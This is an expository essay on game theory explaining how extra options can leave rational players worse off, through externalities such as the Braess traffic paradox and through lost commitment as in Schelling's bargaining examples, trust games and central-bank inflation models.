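# Two ways that extra options hurt in strategic settings: externalities and lost commitment

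## Why an extra option can hurt a rational player

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. In such situations, an extra option can leave a participant worse off even if she reasons perfectly. This can happen because everyone else has the new option too and uses it at her expense, or because others foresee that she may use it and treat her differently from the start. Neither can happen to an ideal decision-maker who acts alone, because no one else can use the option or react to her having it.

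### Deciding alone

Suppose a person can choose any option *a* from a set *A*, and *a* gives her a result worth *u(a)*. The best she can do is the largest *u(a)* in the set. If we add an option *b*, she can ignore it if it is worse than her previous best. Her new maximum is therefore the larger of the old maximum and *u(b)*, so it cannot fall.

An extra option does not hurt a lone decision-maker who is unsure about the state of the world. She picks the option with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs, and whatever those beliefs are, an extra option can only raise that payoff or leave it unchanged. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022), a paper on how changes to a decision problem affect the value of information, includes a related result: removing dominated options, which she never needs to do as well as possible, does not change her best attainable payoff. She can also ignore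 information that does not help her, but against strategic opponents she may prefer to know less, as the online course Game Theory 101 points out.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early, informal version of the argument that an extra option cannot hurt a rational player in a blog post, *Harmful Options* (2008). If you are doing X and someone offers you a Y that you know is worse, you can keep doing X. Most of the post is about the psychology of too much choice, which doesn't affect ideal decision-makers. But Yudkowsky also identifies the argument's limits, which are quite narrow.

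The claim that an extra option can't hurt assumes that choosing takes no effort. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess program. If the only legal move were the winning one, anyone could write an unbeatable program in a single line of code. Real programs use their computing time to evaluate all the other moves.

The chooser also has to judge her options correctly and act on that judgment. She may fail to because of temptation, predictable error, or an inability to tell the options apart. A reader's comment under the post illustrates the last case with the story of the lady and the tiger. Adding a second tiger door to a blind choice between one lady and one tiger raises the chance of meeting a tiger from one half to two thirds. The chooser cannot ignore the extra door because she does not know which one it is.

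The last premise is that the old options are worth the same after *b* arrives as they were before. This often fails when other people are involved, because they may react to what she *could* do. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* uses Gerald Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store. Robbers have little interest in a cashier who can't open the safe. If he is given the means to open it, he becomes a target, and when a robber points a gun at him, he rightly opens it. He has made no mistake, yet he wishes he had never had the option. He could still refuse to open the safe, but refusing is far more dangerous than being unable to open it was.

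The original argument still holds when a new option leaves the old ones unchanged, but the cashier's new option made his old ones worse because of how other people responded to it. This often happens among people who watch and anticipate one another, so the fact that someone can ignore a new option does not show that she is no worse off for having it.

Yudkowsky's own example is a borderline case. In Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment, box A holds a small sum, and a reliable predictor puts a large sum in box B only if it expects the person to take box B alone. Suppose she can at first take only box B, and then gains the right to take both. Yudkowsky holds that an ideally rational agent should not regret the new right. That seems right for an agent who would still take only box B, provided the predictor knows she will. It is less reassuring for an agent who takes whatever is best at the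 moment of choosing, when the boxes are already filled. Standard game theory mostly deals with this second kind of agent, and it assumes that the other players know what such agents are like.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a strategic game by its players, the actions available to each of them, and each player's ranking of the possible outcomes. An option is one of these actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, and it depends on everyone's choices. A player's best response is the option that gives her the highest payoff, given the others' choices. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium, is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'.

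Their example, which uses all of these terms, is a market with one established firm, the incumbent, and one potential competitor. The competitor decides whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war or cooperate. Each cell lists the competitor's payoff first.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor enters** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Competitor stays out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

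The game has two equilibria if we ignore randomized choices. In one, the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates. This is an equilibrium because staying out would give the competitor 1 instead of 2, and fighting would give the incumbent 0 instead of 2. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight and the competitor stays out. This is also an equilibrium because entering would give the competitor 0 instead of 1, and the incumbent gets 5 whatever it planned.

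The equilibrium in which the competitor stays out rests on a plan that the incumbent would not want to carry out. Once the competitor has entered the market, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from cooperating, so its threat to fight is not credible if it can reconsider at that point. The usual way to find the outcome is backward induction, which starts with what the last player to decide would choose, then works back one decision at a time, assuming that each player foresees the later choices. Here the incumbent would cooperate, the competitor foresees this and enters, and both get 2.

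### What it means to say that an option hurts

An option hurts a player if the player does worse in the equilibrium of the game with the option than in the equilibrium of the game without it. In the game in the table, an incumbent without the option to cooperate can only fight. The competitor then gets 0 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent earns 5. If the incumbent can also cooperate, the competitor enters and the incumbent earns 2. Having the option lowers the incumbent's payoff by 3, even though cooperating is its best choice once the competitor has entered.

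The same option raises the competitor's payoff from 1 to 2. So a claim that an option "is harmful" is incomplete unless it specifies who receives the option and who ends up worse off. The option may harm the player who receives it, a different player, or everyone.

The solitary argument about maxima still applies to the payoff a player can guarantee herself whatever the others do, so extra options of her own cannot lower that payoff. An incumbent that can only fight can guarantee itself no more than 0, while one that can also cooperate can guarantee itself 2. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the amount she can guarantee (allowing for randomized choices), so an extra option of her own never hurts her. The incumbent can lose from its option because the two firms' interests partly overlap, since both want to avoid a price war.

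It is harder to tell whether an extra option hurts a player when a game has several equilibria. In the larger market game, the option to cooperate would be harmless if the players settled on "stay out, fight", since the incumbent would still get 5. Backward induction rules out that equilibrium, but only because one firm moves after the other. In other games, it often can't narrow down the equilibria. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, two people want to attend a concert together. The first gets 2 if they meet at the Bach concert and 1 if they meet at the Stravinsky concert, the second has the opposite preference, and both get 0 if they miss each other. If the first person can go only to Bach, the second joins her and she gets 2. If she can also go to Stravinsky and both choose at the same time, they may still meet at Bach, or they may meet at Stravinsky, which gives her 1. In a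 third equilibrium, both randomize, miss each other more often than not, and expect 2/3 each. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium they play, so they don't settle whether the option hurts her.

A cautious standard counts an option as harmful only if its holder does worse in every equilibrium of the larger game. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) meets this standard on a related question, how a rise in a player's own payoffs affects her. In one of its examples, a subsidy for one action leaves a player strictly worse off in all equilibria because she can no longer threaten to take the other action. The market game meets the standard only if we first exclude the equilibrium with the empty threat.

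Extra options can also affect which equilibrium players reach, even if no one uses them. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) proves that a designer who can add actions to a game can make a chosen equilibrium stand out, so that no player prefers any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. The added actions help here even though rational, fully informed players should never take them.

All of these comparisons concern equilibria, and real people do not always play them. In the traveler's dilemma, also in Osborne and Rubinstein, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one also pays the other $5. If both name 300, either could get $304 by naming 299 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at every number above 180, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. If 300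 were the only number allowed, both would get $300, so in equilibrium the freedom to name smaller numbers costs each player $120. Yet of the roughly 21,000 game theory students who answered the question online, only 22 percent chose 180, and 43 percent chose 300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many people care about more than their own dollars. For such people, the equilibrium calculation overstates the harm.

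### Externality and commitment

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the harm done when other people use an option. Two suspects in a robbery can each stay silent or admit to it. Osborne and Rubinstein measure payoffs in years of freedom over the next seven. If both stay silent, each gets 6. If only one admits, that suspect gets 7 and the other gets 0. If both admit, each gets 1.

If silence is the only option, both suspects have 6. When both can also admit, admitting gains a suspect 1 year and takes 6 from the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore admit, and each ends up with 6 + 1 − 6 = 1. The six-year loss is an externality, meaning an effect of one player's action on another's payoff that the acting player does not take into account. Prediction plays no role, since each suspect would admit even if she were certain that the other had already chosen silence. If only one suspect can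 admit, she goes from 6 to 7 and the other falls from 6 to 0. Externality-driven harm is the loss a player suffers because others also have the new option and use it. The best-known case is a new road that lengthens every driver's journey.

The incumbent's loss in the market game has a different source. Only the incumbent gained the option to cooperate, and it lost 3 because the competitor foresaw how it would use that option. Commitment-driven harm is the loss a player suffers because others foresee that the player may use a new option, and respond. It can also affect someone who wants a partner's trust but is visibly free to abuse it.

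The incumbent lacks a credible commitment, a binding of its future choice that others observe and believe. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate," and gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him. Announcing that he will go no higher than $16,000 is useless, because both of them know that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. The buyer saves up to $4,000 by making one of his own options, paying more than $16,000, too expensive to use.

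The bet works only if it is irrevocable and the seller can plainly see it. Schelling notes that the seller might look for the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people at once makes this expensive. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes Harsanyi and Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) credits Selten with later formalizing Schelling's ideas about credible threats and limits on one's own alternatives.

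## Harm from everyone using the option

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's trip take longer. This result is now called the Braess paradox, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated his German article into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. According to *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a page on the website of Braess's university, the result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, because an equilibrium and an optimum differ. When drivers each choose the best route for themselves, the outcome may not be the best one for all of them.

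### Eighteen drivers and a bridge

*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes a small version of the paradox. Eighteen drivers travel from O to D, each choosing a route through A or a route through B. The road from O to A is narrow and costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers using it. The road from A to D is wide and costs each driver 210, however many use it. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, wide from O to B and narrow from B to D.

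With nine drivers on each route, everyone pays 9 × 10 + 210 = 300. This is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched would be the tenth on the other narrow road and would pay 310.

A new free one-way bridge from A to B lets a driver take the first narrow road, cross the bridge and take the second narrow road, avoiding both wide roads. A driver who has reached A can take the wide road for 210, or cross and pay 10 for each driver on the second narrow road, including herself. Since there are only 18 drivers, crossing costs her at most 180, so it saves her at least 30. The same comparison applies at O, where the narrow road to A costs at most 180 and the wide road to B costs 210.

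The bridge route therefore has a lower cost than either old route whatever the other drivers do. Game theorists call such an option strictly dominant. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which had language models play this game, calls the bridge only weakly dominant, which would allow for ties, but there are none with 18 drivers. All 18 drivers take the free bridge, which raises each driver's cost by 20 percent, to 18 × 10 + 18 × 10 = 360.

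### How the loss builds up

The first driver to cross the bridge pays 190 instead of 300. If she used to go through A, she still shares the first narrow road with eight others, which costs her 90, and she becomes the tenth driver on the second, which costs her 100. The nine drivers already on the second narrow road each pay 10 more. She saves 110 and they lose 90 between them, so the total cost falls from 5,400 to 5,380. At this stage the bridge benefits the drivers as a group, though half of them are already worse off.

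The next table follows the costs as more drivers cross, with the remaining drivers divided equally between the old routes.

| Drivers on the bridge | Cost of the bridge route | Cost of an old route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 5,760 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 6,480 |

The bridge lowers the drivers' total cost when only a few use it, and the total is lowest when two, three or four cross. With six, the total returns to its level before the bridge was built. With 12, the bridge users' own costs also return to that earlier level, and with more than 12, every driver is worse off than before. Drivers keep switching because the bridge route always has the lower cost for the person choosing it. The last driver to switch lowers her own cost by 30 and raises the combined cost of the other 17 by 170.

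A driver who sees this and gives up the bridge on her own raises her cost from 360 to 390 (180 for the narrow road and 210 for the wide one), while everyone else's cost drops to 350. If eight drivers gave it up together, four on each old route, they would pay 350 each, slightly less than before. But the ten who stayed on the bridge would pay only 280, and each of the eight would do better by rejoining them, so the eight would not stay off the bridge without a binding agreement.

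Closing the bridge to everyone brings the cost back to 300. A high enough crossing cost has the same effect. If crossing cost 120, the first driver to cross would have a total cost of 310 instead of 300, so nobody would cross. Milchtaich (2006) attributes this kind of inefficiency to congestion externalities and treats the Braess paradox as an extreme case, in which raising the cost of using a network can lower its users' equilibrium costs.

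### Measuring the harm

The harm from others' use of a new option is the difference between a player's equilibrium result when she alone has the option and her result when everyone has it. A driver pays 190 if only she can use the bridge and 360 if everyone can, so the harm is 170. Her own access saved her 110, which leaves a net loss of 60.

If the other 17 drivers get the bridge first instead, her cost rises from 300 to 390, a harm of 90. She then gets access too and saves 30, so the net loss is again 60. The harm is smaller in this order because she used only one of the two narrow roads while the traffic on them grew. Anyone giving a figure for externality-driven harm therefore has to specify whether the player already has the option when the others start using it.

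The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. The new option is to defect, which for the suspects means admitting to the robbery. The table gives a version with different payoffs, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 3 when both can only cooperate, but 1 when both can also defect. A player who alone has the option to defect can use it to raise their payoff from 3 to 5, but that payoff falls to 1 once the other player gets the option and uses it too. Even the first use reduces the combined payoff, from 6 to 5, whereas on the road network the first few uses helped the group.

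Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, argue that a prisoner's dilemma played once shows only that an equilibrium can be inefficient, while the Braess paradox comes from a change in the structure of the network. This contrast assumes that the players had the option to defect from the start. If "defect" is the new option, the prisoner's dilemma also involves a change in structure that leaves everyone worse off.

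Like the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver doesn't need to forecast what the others will do. She would cross the bridge whether everyone else crossed or nobody did. The drivers lose because the roads are full, so they would lose just as much if they kept their choices, and even their access to the bridge, secret until the end.

### When an externality leads to a net loss

Many useful options impose costs on other people, and most of them are still worth having. With ten drivers on the same network, five take each old route, and each driver's cost is 260. Once the bridge opens, all ten cross it, and each driver's cost falls to 200. Each driver's use of the bridge still raises the others' costs. A driver with sole access would have a cost of 110, a saving of 150. The others' use of the bridge adds 90 to her cost, so she saves 60, as does everyone else.

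Everyone loses only if the option stays attractive to individuals as more people use it, and other people's use harms each person more than her own access helps her. On this network, the outcome depends on the number of drivers. If all *n* drivers take the bridge, each pays 20*n*. Without the bridge, each pays 5*n* + 210. These amounts are equal at 14 drivers, and with a few more drivers the bridge does harm.

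The harm doesn't keep growing with the number of drivers, though. *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks* (Rapoport, Gisches and Mak, 2022) gives the equilibria for even numbers of drivers. With 16 to 20 drivers, everyone takes the bridge and is worse off for it. With 22 to 40, only some do, and their share shrinks as the total grows. With 42 or more, nobody does, because the narrow roads are already so busy that a second narrow road takes at least as long as a wide one.

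With more than 21 drivers, crossing the bridge is no longer a dominant strategy, but the bridge can still do harm. With 24, for example, there is an equilibrium in which 18 drivers cross, three take each old route, and everyone pays 420. Without the bridge, they would each pay 330. Drivers now need some idea of how crowded the roads will be, because the best route depends on it. The extra cost still comes from other people's use of the bridge, and nobody treats a driver differently because she can cross.

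*Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, the working-paper version of Milchtaich's article, proves that selfish route choice can leave every user worse off than necessary only if the network contains one of several specific, simple networks. This condition may exclude few large networks. Gisches and Rapoport cite a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that, in random networks, the chance that removing some routes would shorten travel times approaches one as the network grows.

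Evidence from real roads is thinner, and Gisches and Rapoport call it mostly anecdotal. Major road improvements in the center of Stuttgart did not bring the expected benefits, and a 1990 *New York Times* article suggested that closing 42nd Street had a surprising effect on traffic. A 2008 analysis of 246 links in Boston's road network concluded that the paradox is more than an academic curiosity. On real roads, though, the number of drivers and the cost of travel on each road change along with the network, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a single road.

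### What people do when the bridge opens

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the costs. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) ran the 18-driver game with 108 students in six groups. Three groups played 40 rounds without the bridge and then 40 with it, and the other three played in the reverse order. In each round a student received 420 points minus the cost of her journey, so equilibrium play would earn her 120 points without the bridge and 60 with it. After each round the students learned how many people had taken each route.

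Without the bridge, the students divided almost equally, with averages of 9.02 and 8.98 on the two routes. With it, an average of 14.82 took the bridge, while 1.72 and 1.47 took the old routes. These figures, which Goodyear and colleagues reproduce, are averages over all rounds and imply an average cost of roughly 337 with the bridge. But Aoki and colleagues report that by round 40 every student in all six groups was taking the bridge, so each paid the full 360.

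The order of the two games made no difference. Students who had just spent 40 rounds earning about twice as much without the bridge still converged on it. Rapoport and colleagues considered whether the paradox would weaken with experience and rejected the idea. The loss grew with experience because the students took time to abandon the old routes.

Their second experiment gave weaker support. It started with a network of three routes and added two links, which created two new routes. In equilibrium, all 18 students would use the new routes, but after 80 rounds only about two thirds did. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak suggest that the rest may have understood that the old routes were better for the group, or that 80 rounds were too few to reach equilibrium. The students' choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

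An earlier experiment described in the same book used the roads of the 18-driver network but varied the group size. In groups of ten, where the bridge helps, everyone quickly took it. In groups of 20, everyone took longer to switch to the bridge and earned 90 points per round, although an equal split between the old routes would have earned each of them 180. In groups of 40, about 90 percent stayed off the bridge, close to the prediction. Behavior matched the predictions at all three sizes, which is good evidence that the students were responding to the costs of the routes and not simply to the novelty of the bridge.

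All of these groups played the same game many times, which in theory lets people do better than the one-round equilibrium. Pairs sometimes do. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak note that when the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, cooperation tends to decline over the first 20 to 40 rounds and then recover. With more than two players, cooperation usually collapses early and gives way to general defection. The harm from one person's defection is spread over the whole group, choices are anonymous, and nobody can reward or punish a particular player by changing her own behavior.

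More information about the other drivers doesn't seem to help. Gisches and Rapoport had 180 students play on a network with four routes and on the same network with two extra links, which created two more routes. The equilibrium cost was 190 without the links and 240 with them. Half of the groups saw everyone's routes and costs after each round, while in the other half each student saw only the traffic on the roads she had used. Both halves converged to equilibrium on both networks.

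Aoki and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted the bridge. Their 144 students, in eight groups of 18 at a Japanese university, first played 40 rounds without it. They then saw a description of the game with the bridge and said which version they would rather play next. Across all conditions, 83 chose the bridge. Support was highest, at 26 of 36, in the condition that combined a group decision with a payment toward building the bridge. In the control condition it was 20 of 36. All the groups then played 40 rounds with the bridge, and every student earned less than before. In the control condition, average earnings per round fell from about 96 points to 47.

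Earnings fell less in another condition, and Aoki and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to one student who consistently avoided the bridge. But other students must also have taken the old routes some of the time, because the median payoff in that condition was 65. Each driver who stays off the bridge raises every bridge user's payoff by 10 points, so one student staying off would have raised it only from 40 to 50.

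After the rounds with the bridge, the students voted again, and this time only ten of the 144 wanted to keep it. Nearly all the students had kept crossing it until the end, since that was each student's best choice as long as it was open. A majority in every group voted to remove it, and average earnings returned to about 96 points over the next 40 rounds.

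## Harm from others foreseeing the option

The drivers lose because other drivers cross the bridge. Harm from lost commitment, such as the incumbent's loss in the market game, can occur even when only one player gains an option.

Suppose a player gains a new option while everyone else's options stay the same. If the others kept acting as before, the option couldn't hurt her. Commitment-driven harm is the difference between what she would earn in that case and what she earns in equilibrium, where the others take her option into account. She loses overall if this harm exceeds what she would have gained had the others not changed their behavior.

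### The investor and the trustee

An investor decides whether to hand money to a trustee. If she declines, each gets 1. If she invests, the money grows, the trustee shares it, and each gets 3. She invests as long as the trustee can only share.

Now suppose the trustee can also keep everything, which gives him 5 and her 0. Each cell lists the investor's payoff first.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
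|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Investor declines** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Once the investor has invested, the trustee gets 5 by keeping everything and 3 by sharing, so he would keep everything. She foresees this and doesn't invest. The option to keep everything therefore lowers his payoff from 3 to 1, and hers by the same amount, even though he never uses it.

If she had not known about the option, she would have invested and he would have received 5. The option would then have gained him 2. Her response costs him 4, so his net loss is 2.

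The investor may decline to invest even if she isn't certain that the trustee would keep the money. If she thinks he would keep it with probability *p*, she expects 3(1 − *p*) from investing, which is more than 1 only if *p* is below two thirds. If she believes that more than two thirds of trustees would keep everything, and she can't tell which ones, she won't invest, so even a trustee who would have shared ends up with 1.

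The trustee would gain from paying anything less than 2 to remove the option. An enforceable fine of more than 2 for keeping the money would work as well, and he would never have to pay it, because he would then prefer to share. Schelling makes this point about the "right" to be sued, a legal privilege of corporations that sounds like a burden. If others can sue a firm, it can make promises, which lets it borrow money and sign contracts with people it might otherwise harm.

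Sometimes no such promise is available. In another of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but nothing would hold the prisoner to that promise once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, do something of that kind in front of the kidnapper.

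Repeated dealings can replace a binding promise. Suppose the investor and the trustee meet every year, and she never invests again once he has kept the money. By keeping it, he gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. If he values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's, he does at least as well by sharing. Schelling describes a way to turn a one-time exchange into a repeated one. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in small installments, so neither ever risks more than one installment.

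### How weakness can be strength

A bargainer may want to give up an option so that the other side will yield, just as the trustee wants to give one up so that the investor will trust him. In a 1956 essay that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

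The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are one possible version.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first driver's payoff depends on which of the game's three equilibria the drivers reach. In one, only the first driver swerves and gets 1. In another, only the second driver swerves and the first gets 4. In the third, each swerves with probability one half, so they crash a quarter of the time and each expects a payoff of 2.

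Now suppose the first driver pulls out his steering wheel and throws it out of the window, so he can no longer swerve. The second driver sees this. She gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't, so she swerves and he gets 4. Brewminate (2025) credits this idea to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who, according to The New York Review of Books, compared the escalation of international conflicts to Chicken. In a similar example in Schelling's essay, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realizes this and has to give way.

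The option to swerve does not meet the cautious standard for a harmful option, because the first driver also gets 4 in one of the equilibria where he keeps it. Throwing out the wheel gives him certainty about which equilibrium they will reach. He gains at the other driver's expense, whereas a trustee who gives up the option to keep everything helps both himself and the investor. Throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver sees him do it in time to swerve and hasn't thrown out her own.

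Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a general method for making such moves, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of her own payoffs. His worked example has two players, Row and Column, and Column chooses first. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row chooses ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

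If Column chooses I, Row's best reply is i, which gives Column a payoff of 5. If Column chooses II, Row's best reply is ii, which gives Column 2. Column therefore chooses I, and Row gets 2. But suppose that before Column moves, Row arranges to pay a penalty of 5 for choosing i. Row would then choose ii in either case. Column can now get only 1 from I but 2 from II, so it chooses II, and Row gets 5 without ever paying the penalty.

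The same example also shows that an extra option can hurt the player who has it. If Row could choose only ii, Row would get 5. Adding i lowers Row's payoff to 2.

Schelling collected many everyday devices of this kind. Some trucks carried a notice that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks. Time locks on bank vaults serve much the same purpose. A rule at Yale protected instructors from pressure by barring them from changing a grade once it was on record. With a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how she voted, so she can't sell her vote, but nobody can usefully threaten her either. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be mandatory. If a voter could choose to reveal her ballot, others could pressure her to do so.

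It is harder to show that governments and unions gain by limiting their own options. Schelling's essay mentions union officials who stir up their members until the officials can no longer accept a low offer, and American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law. He admits that an observer can seldom tell whether people use the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. It can also backfire if one side commits itself to demanding more than the other can concede. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples. This criticism doesn't affect the logic of the games, but it weakens the case that the tactic works as well in diplomacy as it does in them.

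### When the holder uses the harmful option

The trustee never gets to use the option that hurts him. A central bank may use its harmful option all the time. Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that policymakers who choose the best policy afresh each time can do worse than policymakers who have to follow a rule. Barro and Gordon developed the argument into a well-known model of inflation in 1983. In a simple version, the public first forms an expectation about inflation, and the bank then chooses the actual rate. The bank's payoff is

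2 × (inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × inflation².

The first term is the benefit of surprise inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and employment rises. The second term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than the inflation rate.

Whatever the public expects, raising inflation increases the bank's payoff until the rate reaches 2 and reduces it after that, so the bank chooses 2. The public can work this out, so it expects 2, and there is no surprise. The bank's payoff is 0 − 2 = −2. If a binding rule had fixed inflation at 0, the public would have expected 0 and the bank's payoff would have been 0.

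If the public still expected 0, the bank could choose 2 and get 4 − 2 = 2, a gain of 2 from its freedom to choose. But the change in expectations lowers its payoff by 4, so it loses 2 overall. These are the same numbers as in the trust game.

Unlike the investor, who refuses to deal with the trustee, the public has to deal with the bank, so the bank ends up using its option. People have to set wages and prices based on some expectation of inflation. Once they expect inflation of 2, a bank that chose 0 would get −4, because wages would be too high and employment would fall. Choosing 2 is also bad for the bank, but less bad than choosing 0, even though the inflation no longer raises employment.

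A binding rule has its own disadvantage if circumstances change. Suppose a point of surprise inflation is worth 4 in half of all years and 0 in the rest, and the bank learns which kind of year it is only after the public has formed its expectation. A bank that is free to choose sets inflation at 4 in the first kind of year and 0 in the second, so the public expects 2. The bank's payoff is 0 in both kinds of year, the same as under the rule. Freedom would be better than the rule if the benefit varied more, and worse if it varied less. If the benefit were 1 in half of all years and 3 in the rest, for example, the rule would be better by 1.5.

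### What changes when the holder can commit

The trustee and the bank lose because they cannot bind themselves before the others decide. Game theorists call a player who can do so a leader. The leader commits to a strategy, and the other player, the follower, observes it and responds. If the strategy is a lottery over several options, the follower sees the odds but not the result.

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, state that in games with two players and finitely many options, a leader's payoff never falls when the leader gains strategies. When both players choose simultaneously, gaining strategies can raise or lower a player's equilibrium payoff.

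A leader with a new strategy can still commit to any of the old ones, and the follower will respond as before because its payoffs against them have not changed. The leader therefore chooses like a lone decision-maker picking the best item from a longer list. Without commitment, a player can't convince the others that she will play an old strategy, because they know she will switch if the new one gives her a higher payoff.

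Leonardos and Melolidakis build on von Stengel and Zamir (2010), who considered games in which a follower has several equally good responses. The leader's payoff may then depend on which one the follower picks, so there is a range of possible payoffs. The result holds for both ends of the range. Von Stengel and Zamir also proved that, in games without such ties, a leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of simultaneous play. With ties, a leader can do worse than in the best of those equilibria.

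Whether the option to keep everything hurts the trustee depends on whether he can commit. Suppose he can bind himself to a lottery in which he keeps everything with a probability just below two thirds and otherwise shares. The investor then expects slightly more than 1, so she invests. The trustee expects almost 4⅓, from a one-third chance of 3 and a two-thirds chance of 5, compared with 3 if he could only share. The option therefore raises his expected payoff by about 1⅓ when he can commit and lowers it by 2 when he can't.

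Leonardos and Melolidakis suggest a more extreme example, based on a version of the traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100. Both travelers again receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 passes from the higher claimant to the lower one. Suppose the first traveler can claim only 100, while the second can claim any whole number in the range. The second traveler does best by claiming 99, which gives him 101 and leaves the first with 97.

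If she can also claim 99, he expects her to undercut him, so he claims 98 and she gets 96. Each further number added to her options, in descending order, lowers her payoff by another 1. Once she can claim any number from 3 to 100, he claims 2 and she gets nothing. Adding 2 to her options helps her a little, since both travelers then claim 2 and receive 2. Overall, the extra options reduce her payoff from 97 to 2 and his from 101 to 2.

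Neither traveler sees the other's claim before choosing, but he can work out what she will claim if he knows her options and incentives.

If she could commit first, the extra numbers would help her. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that her best commitment is to claim 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. His best reply is 99, and each gets 98⅓ on average, more than the 97 she gets if she can claim only 100. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that people in experiments also make high claims, but those people had no way to commit.

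Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that a leader gains nothing from commitment in games where a change of strategy that helps the player who makes it never helps the other player. This class is wider than the class of games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but in both, giving a player extra options can't lower her equilibrium payoff.

### Whether others can see the commitment

Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that convincing others of a commitment takes evidence as well as words. A person can send a signed check by mail but can't prove over the telephone that she has signed one. People mostly rely on contracts, reputations and visible sacrifices for this evidence, though AI agents may have other means.

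Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, shows how a leader's payoff depends on what the follower can observe. He is interested in security, where guards choose a patrol every day and an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. The guards can build a reputation only for the parts of the patrol that an outsider can see. In one of his examples, the leader has four options and the follower has two, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

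| | Follower chooses A | Follower chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Leader chooses b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader chooses c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Leader chooses d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower can't observe anything, the leader chooses *a*, which is better for her than her other options whatever the follower does. The follower replies with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can observe how often the leader chooses each option, the leader can split her choices evenly between *a* and *b*, which makes A and B equally good for the follower. If she chooses *b* slightly more often, the follower prefers A, and the leader gets about 6.5.

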